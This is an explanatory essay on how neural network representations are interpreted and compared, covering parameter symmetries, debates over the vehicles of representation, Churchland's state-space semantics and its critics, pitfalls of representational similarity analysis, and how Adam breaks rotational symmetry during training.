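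Automorphisms also make it harder to match two networks. A LessWrong discussion, *Coordinate free interpretability theory*, suggests that if models trained on similar data share a structure that is large or irregular enough to be unique, researchers could use it to find the transformation from one model's internal space to the other's. A regular ring of the days of the week would not be enough, because seven rotations would lay one model's ring exactly over the other's and only one of them would match each day to the same day.

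### Symmetries that change distances

The reply to the original argument is simplest for rotations, which preserve the distances between vectors, and harder to apply to parameter symmetries that change distances. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) derives such a case for networks without nonlinearities, where the next layer can undo any invertible matrix Q applied to the hidden vectors. Applying Q generally changes the table of similarities between those vectors, because the table depends on QᵀQ, which is the identity only when Q is a rotation or reflection. Theiss and colleagues showed that nonlinear networks with spare units have similar symmetries.

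Suppose the ring of days lies in a hidden layer without a nonlinearity. An engineer stretches the first axis by a factor of 3 and divides the matching weights in the next layer by 3. The circle becomes an ellipse, and the distances from Tuesday's vector change as follows.

| Distance from Tuesday to | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| Wednesday | 0.87 | 2.55 |
| Sunday | 1.56 | 1.56 |

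Tuesday is now nearer to Sunday than to Wednesday. We can still adjust the old interpretation to match the stretch, so that each input keeps its target. But suppose we adopt a theory on which the vectors represent the days because nearby vectors stand for nearby days. The original network meets this condition and the stretched one does not, although both give the same answer to every question. On this theory, what a network represents can vary while its behaviour stays the same.

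A defender could accept that result, which isn't absurd in general. Two pupils might give the same answers in arithmetic when one has memorised the tables and the other works them out. But the pupils reach their answers in different ways, whereas the two networks differ in only one layer, and every number from the next layer onwards is the same. If the networks did represent different things, it is hard to see what that difference would explain.

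Another option is to transform the relation along with the interpretation. Let V be a relation among the original vectors, such as lying less than 1 apart. In the stretched network, we replace V with the relation that holds between two vectors if V holds between them once we undo the stretch. This always restores the fit, but it may make fitting too easy. If we could undo any map, including one that reshuffles the days at random, we would be back to Newman's relations constructed to fit. The defender therefore needs to allow only changes that the network's own weights can cancel.

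It seems better to choose relations that survive such changes from the start. In this example, we can measure the distance between two vectors after the next layer's weights have acted on them. If those weights form the matrix W, the distance between vectors a and b is the length of W(a − b). In the rewritten network, the vectors are ga and gb and the weights are Wg⁻¹, so we get

Wg⁻¹(ga − gb) = W(a − b),

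and the distance is the same. For an attention head, the dot product between a query and a key would serve the same purpose.

Mallory's account of structural representation favours relations of this kind because it counts only relations that some operation exploits. He distinguishes the number of dimensions along which a medium can vary from the number that the system's operations are sensitive to, since a medium can gain dimensions that no operation uses. His example is a recurrent network, an older design that compresses a text into a single running vector. No operation in it compares the vectors for two words, so on his account the distances between those vectors don't represent anything, however well they match the world.

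This choice makes the structure of the ring depend on the later weights as well as on the vectors. If the next layer used only the first coordinate of the ring, for example, Tuesday and Sunday would be at distance zero, because both have a first coordinate of 0.62. A defender can reply that differences shouldn't count if nothing responds to them, but this gives up the idea that we can tell what a layer represents from the shape of its activations alone.

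The 2018 paper proves that two networks trained on the same statistics, starting from small random weights, end up with identical tables of similarities in their hidden layers, so those layers can differ only by rotations or reflections. For networks that learn this way, raw distance may be a safe guide in practice. But this is a fact about which networks training tends to produce. It doesn't show that raw distance determines what they represent, since an engineer could stretch the layer afterwards without changing the network's answers.

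### Which internal states are the vehicles?

So far we have taken whole activation vectors to be the vehicles. If single coordinates were the vehicles instead, the choice of axes would matter much more, because it would change what each coordinate represents. The first coordinate of the ring is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so it indicates how near a day is to Monday. If we turn the axes by a seventh of a circle, the first coordinate indicates how near a day is to Tuesday.

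Philosophers have recently raised a related problem about brains. Some hold that what a brain state represents depends partly on the purposes of the researchers who describe it, but that the vehicles of representation are real parts or processes of the brain. Mace (2025), in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, argues that it is premature to be confident that the vehicles are real. Scientists usually take something to be real when they can find it again at other times, with other instruments and in other individuals. But they often don't know which similarities matter for deciding whether they have found the same vehicle again.

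For example, researchers can genetically modify an animal so that its active neurons glow green, which marks the group active in a particular memory. To find the "same" group in another animal, they have to decide whether to look for the same arrangement of active neurons, the same connections among them or the same connections to later regions. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since connections vary between brains and even within one brain from moment to moment. Single neurons raise a similar problem, because the vehicle might be an individual spike of activity, a sequence of spikes or the average rate of spiking.

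Mace considers two alternatives to finding the same vehicle twice. The first is to build a better instrument for detecting vehicles, but researchers could check that it works only if they already knew which patterns are vehicles. The second is to manipulate a pattern and look for effects on behaviour, but current interventions in the brain are too coarse to show exactly which part of the pattern produced the effect.

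In the later essay *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace splits the problem in two. "Vehicle indefinity" is uncertainty about a vehicle's boundaries, such as which neurons belong to a group. "Vehicle disjunctivism" is uncertainty about which of several candidates is the vehicle, such as whether molecules, synapses or groups of neurons store a memory. Researchers often deal with blurry boundaries by ignoring detail, for example by recording only the percentage of neurons active in a region. This makes the group easier to find again, but it doesn't rule out synapses or molecules as the vehicle. Mace describes both problems as gaps in our knowledge and suggests being pragmatic about vehicles as well as about what they represent.

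Artificial networks avoid much of this difficulty. An engineer has a record of every weight and activation, and can change one of them while holding the rest fixed, which Mace says is impossible in a brain. But even a complete record doesn't tell us when two networks have the same kind of vehicle. Mace takes up four conditions that Shea proposed for artificial networks in a 2007 paper, *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems*. A way of sorting a network's states into types of vehicle should

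1. capture some property of the mechanism by which the network does its task;
2. abstract away from individual weights and particular patterns of activation;
3. allow different networks trained on the same task to share the same types; and
4. help explain how the network gets the right answers for new inputs that were not in its training data.

These conditions help us judge which differences between equivalent networks matter. If we sort the states on the ring by their first coordinate, two networks that differ only by a compensated rotation will have different types of vehicle, which goes against the second and third conditions. If we instead sort the states by whether the network answers questions about Tuesday correctly, the two networks will share a type, but that type gives no information about the mechanism, so it fails the first condition.

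Shea's own proposal, that the vehicles are clusters of activation vectors, does better. The vectors that a network produces for Tuesday in different sentences form a cluster, and two networks can share a set of clusters even if their coordinates differ. A new sentence about Tuesday typically produces a vector in the same cluster. Later layers then process that vector much as they processed the vectors from training sentences, which helps explain why the network answers correctly.

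Even clusters can depend on distances that don't affect the network's behaviour. Suppose the vectors for Tuesday differ slightly from one another along some axis of a layer without a nonlinearity. An engineer could stretch that axis a hundredfold and compensate in the next layer, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. The vectors for Tuesday might then lie further from one another than from the vectors for Monday, and a researcher using raw distance to find clusters could miss the group. To meet Shea's third condition, we would have to measure closeness by how the next layer responds.

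Mace adapts the conditions to neuroscience but warns that the second is risky. Researchers who ignore detail may group states that work as different vehicles, or may leave out something a vehicle needs in order to represent. In an artificial network, parameter symmetries offer some protection against this mistake because they show exactly which differences the rest of the network can cancel. They don't show whether the vehicles are single vectors, clusters or directions, since a compensated rotation rotates all of these together.

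Uncertainty about vehicles could still make us uncertain about targets if we had to know what a vehicle represents before we could identify it. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscience works this way. Experimenters look for activity that correlates with, say, a visual feature, provisionally treat the activity as representing that feature, and then revise their views about the vehicle and its content together. They might first take the vehicle to be a neuron's firing rate and later conclude that it is the timing of the neuron's spikes. Mace and Roskies are arguing against Frances Egan, who holds that vehicles are real but that descriptions of their content are a "gloss" outside the scientific theory.

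In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the feature in the experiment helps to determine the content but is not itself the content. A theorist might start by assuming that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, use that assumption to find the structures involved, and then correct it. Egan thinks this shows only that a provisional label helped to find the vehicle.

The ring of days supports Egan's distinction. Researchers can find the ring by checking which vectors accompany the words "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, without deciding whether the vectors represent days or words. But Mace and Roskies are right that a different label can lead researchers to different vehicles. A researcher who assumes that Llama-3.1-8B works out weekdays by moving round a circle would study the ring. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds ordinary numbers and converts the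 result, so a researcher explaining its answers would also have to look for the states that carry the sum.

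## If two systems have the same geometry, do they represent the same thing?

Clusters of activation vectors can have the same arrangement in two networks even if the networks share no coordinates. Philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether this means that matching clusters represent the same things. The networks they discussed had only a few hidden units.

### Content as a position in activation space

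Paul Churchland, a philosopher who used artificial networks to think about the brain, proposed in 1989 that closeness in activation space captures similarity of meaning. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, explain the idea with one of Churchland's diagrams, a three-dimensional space for faces. Each axis stands for a feature. A face's position on the nose-width axis, for example, gives how wide the system takes its nose to be. Faces that look alike lie close together. Churchland thought a realistic space for faces would need at least twenty axes.

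*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists some attractions of the view. It would explain why different people judge similarity in much the same way, why we recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore objected that we can compare positions only within a single space. If one person's space has an axis for nose width and another's doesn't, it is unclear what "the same position" would mean. Two people have the same space only if their axes stand for the same properties. But whether two axes stand for the same property is a question about sameness of meaning, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

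Fodor and Lepore also thought that Churchland's view led to holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. No two people have exactly the same thoughts, so holism seems to imply that no two people share any thought. Communication and language learning would then be impossible.

### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell replied that comparing the axes is unnecessary. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space. To measure this, they correlated the two sets of distances, as researchers now do in RSA.

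They tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data recorded how strongly each sample reflected light of different wavelengths. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways:

- *Real:* twelve numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of twelve wavelengths.
- *Binary:* the same twelve measurements, each written as eight binary digits.
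- *Gaussian:* the same twelve measurements, each written as a bump of activity across five input units.
- *Sequential:* only the sample's serial number in the data file, with one input unit for each of its three digits.

Every network had three hidden units. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights.

| What they compared | Correlation between distances |
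|---|---|
| Real and Gaussian inputs | Nearly 1 |
| Binary inputs and real or Gaussian inputs | About 0.6 |
| Sequential inputs and any others | Almost none |
| Hidden layers of networks with the same encoding | Above 0.87 |
| Hidden layers of networks with different encodings, leaving out sequential | Above 0.8 |
| Hidden layers of sequential networks and any others | Somewhat lower |

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the real and sequential encodings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Larger networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.93 when they used the same encoding. Their hidden layers correlated with the inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so copying the inputs does not explain this similarity. Networks with different encodings had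 a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. They concluded that they had found the criterion of similar content that Fodor and Lepore had asked for.

The experiments are good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at the same geometry, but the sequential networks make it harder to conclude that they represent the same thing. These networks received no measurements of light, and could sort the colours only because the file listed the samples by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows. A state in such a network may represent a stretch of the list rather than red, and finding similar distances in a network that did receive the measurements would not settle which.

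The task alone may also produce similar distances. A network that sorts inputs into five groups tends to give each group its own cluster. Suppose that every cluster shrank to a point and the five points were equally far apart, which is possible with four or more hidden units. A network that sorted photographs into five kinds of animal, with equally many in each group, would then have the same distances as the colour network, and their correlation would be 1 whichever animal we paired with red. Real clusters are less regular, so one pairing would usually fit best, but that would not make a state for cats represent red.

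### Neurons as axes and properties as axes

In 1998, Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a "decisive answer" to the objection. In passages that Fodor and Lepore quote, he argues that the method can find similarities between networks even if they differ in their connections, sensory inputs and number of neurons. If two spaces with different numbers of axes each contain a solid of the same shape, we can compare the solids within the part of each space that they occupy. For example, a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 is the same triangle whether it is drawn on paper or made of string stretched across a room, although each corner needs two coordinates on the paper and three in the room.

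This is Churchland's best answer. It lets us compare two people's states even if they have different numbers of neurons or their neurons don't correspond one to one. If content depends on a state's place in the shape, we also don't need to know what the axes stand for.

Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland has answered a different question. The axes in the diagram of faces were properties such as nose width, but the axes in the networks that Laakso and Cottrell measured are units, and a coordinate gives only how active a unit is. A match between two such spaces is therefore a match between patterns of activity, and Churchland still needs a reason to think that states in matching positions have similar contents. Assuming that mental states are physical doesn't provide one, because it implies at most that the same kind of brain state always has the same kind of content, and states in matching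 positions in two different brains need not be of the same kind.

*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives a simple example of two people who place dogs at the same positions on different scales, and so think different things about them. One person places dogs at "small" on a scale of size and "medium" on a scale of speed. The other places dogs at "small" on a scale of usefulness and "medium" on a scale of furriness.

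Fodor and Lepore's examples mostly concern spaces with extra axes. Suppose one person places rocks in a space with axes for hardness, colour and weight. A second person agrees about all three, but also has an axis for animacy and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, and rocks have the same position on the shared axes, but the two people hardly have the same concept of a rock.

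This example works against Churchland's idea of finding one space inside another, but less well against Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Suppose both people place rocks at (8, 6) and turtles at (5, 2) on scales of hardness and weight. If we ignore colour, the distance between rocks and turtles is 5 for the first person. Suppose the second person also places rocks at 12 and turtles at 0 on a scale of animacy, which makes their distance 13. A researcher who compared distances would therefore detect the disagreement, as long as they tested turtles as well as rocks.

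Fodor and Lepore ask how large a difference must be before two people have different concepts. They imagine two people who agree about Nebraska, except that one also has a view about how far it is from Guadalajara, a city the other has never heard of. They see no principled way to decide how much this difference matters, or to compare two people who give the same axis different importance. Laakso and Cottrell's measure produces a number in such cases, but the number depends on which concepts the researcher includes, and the measure weights every pair of them equally.

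Churchland could distinguish size from usefulness by appealing to causes. According to Fodor and Lepore, he had come to accept that causal relations to the world determine what the axes represent. They ask why position should then matter at all. If a state represents red because red things cause it, another state could represent dogs because dogs cause it.

That reply leaves out the possibility that causes determine which things a system's states are about, while the geometry describes how the system groups those things. But anyone who takes this view no longer holds that geometry determines content. Laakso and Cottrell's method already relies on causes to some extent, because they paired vectors from two networks when the same colour sample had produced both.

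Fodor and Lepore give a separate argument against replacing sameness of content with similarity. If Ann wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds, we can explain why she goes there. If she believes only that the shop sells zircons, the explanation fails, although zircons are very like diamonds. Similar things can still differ in the respect that matters. Likewise, Monday and Tuesday have neighbouring vectors on the ring, but a network that used one in place of the other would give wrong answers. The argument doesn't count against measuring similarity, but it suggests that a high score is a poor substitute for knowing which differences affect what a system does.

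### Systems with different histories

Fodor and Lepore also raised the collateral information problem, which arises because people with different histories know different things about the same subject, as in the Nebraska example. Calvo Garzón (2003) argues in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* that Churchland's defenders cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to solve it.

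The design of the simulations gives some support to this objection. The networks differed in encoding, starting weights and size, but they all learned the same five labels for samples from the same collection. A better test would use networks with different knowledge about an overlapping subject, such as one trained on colours and fruit and another trained on colours and flags. The experiment would show whether the distances between colours are similar in both. If they are, Churchland could say that differences in background knowledge need not disturb the geometry, but he would still need a reason to treat the matching states as having the same content.

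Similar geometry is better evidence that two systems can make the same distinctions than that they represent the same thing. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, once the researcher has transformed the activity so that noise is equal in every direction, a full table of distances captures the information available to any linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the units' activity like the one a later unit computes. So if two systems have the same distances for a set of inputs, later stages in both could make the same distinctions among those inputs. But the two systems could still be responding to different features of the inputs.

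### Distances and angles

The preprint *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) gives several examples of such systems. In the simplest, each input has two features, so it is a point in a plane. Two systems turn the inputs into internal vectors in different ways. For inputs x and y, the dot products between the internal vectors are as follows, where σ is a constant.

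System 1: exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

System 2: x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Functions like these, which give the dot product without computing the internal vectors, are called kernels. System 1's kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs, while System 2's depends only on the angle between them, as seen from the origin. The internal vectors are also very different, since System 1 needs infinitely many dimensions and System 2 places every input on a circle.

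Dujmović and colleagues compared the two systems on two sets of inputs, each with 50 points scattered around each of two centres.

| Imaginary inputs | Centres | Distance between centres | Angle between centres | Correlation between the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° | High |
| Dogs and aeroplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° | Low |

For the birds and bicycles, points that are far apart are also at a wide angle to each other, so the two systems have similar geometries. The dogs and aeroplanes are just as far apart, but their centres lie in the same direction from the origin. System 1 separates these two groups, but System 2 mostly does not. A researcher who tested only birds and bicycles might conclude that the systems work in the same way.

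### Classifiers that rely on one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues next trained a normal VGG-16 network, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They measured the distances between the network's activation patterns for the categories. They then searched for ten pixel positions, one per category, so that the distances between pixels closely followed the distances between categories, with a rank correlation above 0.9. If the normal network had similar patterns for cats and dogs, for example, the pixel for cats would be near the pixel for dogs. They added a pixel to every photograph at the position for its category and trained new networks on the modified photographs.

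These networks learned to use only the pixel. They classified the images almost perfectly when the pixel was present and performed close to chance when it was absent. The normal network did equally well with or without it. For comparison, Dujmović and colleagues also trained networks on images in which the distances between pixel positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the normal network's distances. The table gives the RSA scores between each kind of pixel network and the normal network at the last convolutional layer.

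| Distances between pixel positions | Score on images without the pixel | Score on images with the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the normal network's distances | Low | About as high as between two normal networks |
| Have no correlation with them | Low | Much lower |
| Have a negative correlation with them | Low | Lowest |

All three kinds of pixel network solve the task in the same way, so the differences in the last column come from where the researchers put the pixels. The score also depends on the test images, because the best match disappears when the pixel is removed from them. CIFAR-10 photographs vary a lot within each category, so Dujmović and colleagues tested only the five images per category closest to the category's average pattern. This probably favoured a high score, because with less variation inside the categories, the score mostly reflects distances between categories,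 which the pixels had been placed to match.

They repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers put a small white patch on each image, choosing its position by category so that the distances between patches followed the distances in the monkeys' brain activity. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the brain data as well as normal networks did. The match was significantly worse when the patches were in other positions, and it was low for all the patch networks when the test images had no patch.

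The monkeys were recorded viewing the original images, without the patch, whereas a strict comparison would give both systems the same inputs. Still, the patch networks' score cannot come from representing objects as the monkeys did, because these networks could barely classify the objects without the patch.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the pixel positions to fit the geometry they wanted to match, and real images might never contain such a convenient feature. In a final study, they therefore ignored the brain data when placing the pixels. They used 910 images of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects. They put the pixels for living things near one another and away from those for objects, and grouped the pixels for faces and for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels matched activity in the human inferior temporal cortex as well as normal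 networks did, whereas networks trained on randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

Cats and dogs are more like each other than either is like an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture. So a system that responded only to texture could happen to have roughly the same distances between categories as one that responded only to shape. In a related workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), the same researchers argue that current image sets probably contain correlated features like these. They haven't shown that such features explain the published similarities between networks and brains. To find out, they recommend testing systems on more varied images and changing one feature at a time.

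### Do different features mean different contents?

The pixel experiments show that the score can be high even when the networks rely on different features. To conclude that the pixel network and the normal network represent different things, we need a further premise about what determines a state's content. One candidate is that a state represents whatever feature of the input produces it. The pixel network's state for dogs would then represent a pixel in a certain place, and the normal network's would represent something about how dogs look.

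But we don't always describe representation that way. If one doctor recognises measles from the rash and another from a blood test, both end up with a belief about measles. Similarly, someone could say that both networks represent dogs, because training shaped both to answer "dog" for photographs with that label. The pixel network would just be bad at recognising them. If that is right, the two networks represent the same content but detect it in different ways, and their matching geometry isn't misleading about content.

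Dujmović and colleagues describe this as a choice between externalism and holism. Externalists hold that content depends on relations to things in the world, while holists hold that it depends on how a system's states relate to one another. For a holist, if the distances between states match in two systems, their representations match by definition. Dujmović and colleagues point out that a holist would still lose information about mechanism, such as whether a system identifies objects by their shape or by the way they reflect light.

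The pixel experiments raise another difficulty for holists. The two networks' distances match closely for images with the pixel and poorly for images without it. Holists must therefore say which images count, or accept that the two networks represent things similarly relative to one set of images and differently relative to another. They could require a match across every possible input, but no study could test that.

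People who aren't holists usually treat matching geometry as evidence of shared content, because they think a good match would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. The experiment with human brain data weakens this argument, since the way the categories naturally group together was enough to produce a match between very different systems.

### Recovering labels from relations

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, argues that relations inside a network can determine what its parts represent. He starts from the observation that a computer can decode the same string of bits as a picture or as music, but a brain state in which someone consciously sees a red square could not equally well be one of seeing a green square. He suggests that the relations among a system's parts might explain this difference.

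He measures ambiguity by the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R. If k interpretations are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ k bits. For the regular ring, the seven shifts of the week give log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If only one interpretation were possible, the entropy would be zero.

Lässig trained 1,000 networks with each training method to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit, and each output unit had 50 incoming weights. He calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of output units, which gave a ten-by-ten table. He then shuffled the units and tried to work out from the table which digit each one stood for.

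His main method averaged the tables of five networks with known labels to make a reference. For each of ten test networks, he then searched all 3,628,800 orderings of the output units for the one that best fitted the reference. He also trained a separate network, the learned decoder, to identify a unit's digit from the table.

| How Lässig trained the digit networks | Accuracy of matching to the reference | Accuracy of the learned decoder |
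|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 10% |
| Standard training | 38% | About 25% |
| Training with dropout | 100% | About 75% |

Guessing would give 10%. Dropout randomly switches off some hidden units during training, in this case 20%. Lässig suggests that it makes output units for similar digits use similar weights, so the pattern of similarities becomes more distinctive.

The method works only if the pattern of similarities between units is uneven. When Lässig kept only two output units, the decoder did no better than guessing, because the first unit is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. With all ten, it did 7.4 times better than guessing. Matching to a reference also worked well between networks with different hidden layers.

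For dropout networks, Lässig concludes that the remaining entropy is zero, given the context of the experiment. This is a strong claim to base on ten test networks, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. Still, the result is far above chance and shows that networks trained separately on the same digits can develop very similar relations among their output units.

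This may not settle what the units represent. The digit networks with and without dropout recognised digits about equally well, and in both the designer decided which output unit stands for 3. That unit's meaning is just as definite after standard training, even though the method then recovers only 38% of the labels. So an output unit can have a definite meaning that we cannot work out from its relations to the other output units.

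The measure also depends on a list of possible answers. Lässig's reference networks come with the labels 0 to 9, and the search only assigns those labels to units. Adding seven musical notes to the seven possible interpretations of the ring of days would raise the entropy from 2.8 to 3.8 bits without changing the network. Lässig accepts that he measured the entropy given a context, which includes the kind of network, its training data and what the decoder is meant to find.

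He replies that much of the context may be recoverable too. A decoder could tell whether a network had learned from digits or from Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. A decoder trained on many kinds of network might eventually need no context. But the decoder in this test was again choosing between given candidates, here only two, and had learned from labelled examples of both. A longer list would make the task harder and the result more impressive, but someone would still have to supply the list and the labels.

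A museum could use the ten digit shapes as signs for its ten galleries. If an engineer trained networks to sort pictures of the signs by gallery, using the same images and starting weights as Lässig, training would produce exactly the same networks, but the output unit for 3 would now stand for, say, the Egyptian gallery. If we labelled the reference networks with gallery names, Lässig's method would recover those names as accurately as it recovered the digits. The method matches units that have the same role, and the labels on the reference networks determine whether we call that role "3" or "Egypt".

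The relations among the output units also don't establish that the unit represents a shape in both cases. Suppose we rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way before training, so that the digits became scattered dots. Lässig's networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so if we rearranged the starting weights to match, training would produce the same network with its input units in a different order. The table for the output units would be unchanged.

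The same example limits what we can conclude from another of Lässig's experiments. He trained a decoder to estimate how far each input unit's pixel is from the centre of the image, using only the relations among the input units' weights. Its estimates explained up to 84% of the variation in distance. In a network trained on the rearranged images, the decoder would still place the same units near the centre, even if their pixels were in the corners. It detects the role that central pixels usually play in pictures of digits, which indicates a pixel's position only if the images have the usual layout.

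Lässig is right that his decoders find structure that exists in the networks, which makes them different from an arbitrary convention for decoding a file. He also connects his results with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that separately trained models come to have similar representations. If they do, one reference could serve for many models, but we would still need to know what the units in the reference represent.

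### Matching concepts with concepts

Suppose Joan and John both have a concept of mushrooms, but only Joan knows that mushrooms grow from spores. We can ask which of John's concepts corresponds to Joan's mushroom concept, and what either concept is about. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, answer only the first question. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, finds which concepts to pair from the distances alone, whereas Laakso and Cottrell knew in advance which vectors to pair.

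For every possible pair of concepts, one from each system, the algorithm stores a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the pair is doing as a match. All the numbers start close to 0.5, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts them in two ways:

- It raises a pair's number if the two concepts have similar distances to other concepts that already seem to match. The similarity between distances E and F is e^(−|E − F|), which is 1 when they are equal.
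- It lowers a pair's number if either concept has another promising match.

After 4,000 rounds, the algorithm accepts every pair with a number above 0.55.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the matching method on random points in a plane and a slightly distorted copy of them. With distortions of 0.3%, it matched all the points correctly less than half the time for systems of three points, 74% of the time for five and 92% for fifteen. A random one-to-one matching of fifteen points would be right less than once in a trillion attempts. Larger systems do better because each point has more relations that set it apart. These results count against Fodor and Lepore's view that two people's concepts are comparable only if their spaces have the same axes. However, the distortions were very small, and when they rose to 0.6%, the success rate for fifteen points fell to 17%.

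Giving the algorithm one correct pair in advance greatly improved its matching. With fifteen points and 0.6% distortion, it matched 31% of points correctly without this help. If the known pair had fixed only its own match, the figure would have risen to at most 35.6%, but the actual improvement was much larger because each correct match helps to find others. A known pair helps even more when the points form a regular ring. Two rings of seven evenly spaced points have 14 matchings that preserve distance. One known pair reduces these to two, which are mirror images, and a second leaves only one.

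Goldstone and Rogosky say that the basic algorithm does not connect concepts to the world, and that finding equivalent concepts doesn't tell us what they mean. They describe a thought experiment by Putnam in which the rivers on a distant planet contain a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth has an exact double there, with the same internal states. The distances among one person's concepts therefore match those among the other's, and the algorithm could match the concepts perfectly. Putnam argues that the person on Earth is still thinking about water and the double about the other liquid.

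Anyone who thinks content depends only on what is inside the head will reject Putnam's conclusion. This disagreement is about what determines content, so measuring the distances more precisely wouldn't resolve it.

Goldstone and Rogosky suggest extending the algorithm to match concepts directly with measurable things in the world. Someone would first have to choose what to measure, and the choice would matter because domains as different as the ring road and the machine's cycle can fit the same vectors perfectly.

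## What makes a basis privileged, and do trained networks have one?

A basis is privileged when something about the network distinguishes its axes from those of a rotated basis. An architecture does this if one of its operations treats each coordinate separately. A training method can also do it by favouring solutions that line up with the axes. A network may also come to rely on particular directions that don't lie along any axis, but this doesn't make the basis privileged.

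### Axes that the architecture fixes

In a ReLU layer, the architecture privileges a basis before training starts, because the surrounding weights cannot compensate for a general rotation. Only the order and scale of the axes remain arbitrary, or their order and signs if the units use tanh.

Some operations single out less than a full set of axes. RoPE assigns each pair of query and key coordinates its own plane, but an engineer can still rotate and rescale within that plane without changing the function. LayerNorm's mean subtraction singles out only the all-ones direction. But at a language model's output, each unit stands for a particular word or piece of a word, so even reordering the units changes the function.

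Once the normalization step is accounted for, any rotation of a transformer's residual stream leaves the network's output unchanged, provided the weights that read from and write to the stream are adjusted to match. If the stream of a trained transformer has special axes, they therefore probably come from training.

### A training step with two parameters

Training changes the weights in small steps. Each step uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient g by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameters. Adam, the usual method for language models, computes a separate step size for each parameter:

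Gradient descent: θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηgᵢ

Adam: θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηmᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

Here mᵢ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction, mᵢ equals gᵢ and vᵢ equals gᵢ², so Adam moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about η, whatever the gradient's size.

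Suppose there are two parameters, the gradient is (3, 4) and η is 0.1. We can take the step in the original axes, or rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), take the step there and rotate back.

| | Gradient | Gradient descent's step | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original axes | (3, 4) | (−0.3, −0.4) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| In the rotated axes | (5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |
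| The rotated step, rotated back | (3, 4) | (−0.3, −0.4) | (−0.06, −0.08) |

Rotating the coordinates of parameter space doesn't change the step gradient descent takes, but it changes both the direction and length of Adam's step. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces the difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry. Under the rotation that takes (3, 4) to (5, 0), squaring the entries and then rotating gives (18.2, 2.4), whereas rotating first and then squaring gives (25, 0). Reordering the parameters or flipping their signs doesn't change Adam's step.

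Gradient descent also breaks some parameter symmetries. Equivalent networks that differ by a rotation stay equivalent during training, but those that differ by an unequal rescaling do not. For example, if we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the gradient for the incoming weights becomes a tenth as large. Each step for those weights is therefore a hundredth as large as before when measured on the original scale.

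The choice between gradient descent and Adam affects which of the equivalent versions of a network training is likely to produce, but it doesn't remove a symmetry from the finished network. An engineer can still rotate the residual stream of a transformer trained with Adam and adjust the weights to match. If neither the starting weights nor anything else in the model favours a direction, gradient descent is equally likely to produce any rotated version. Adam may favour versions whose large activations lie along the axes.

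Singh tested whether the choice of coordinates affects training inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The models in each pair started with the same function but differently rotated queries and keys, and they received the same data in the same order. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair, whose starting weights differed by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the heads' scores differed by 56% in the rotated pairs. With gradient descent on small batches of data (SGD), the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs.

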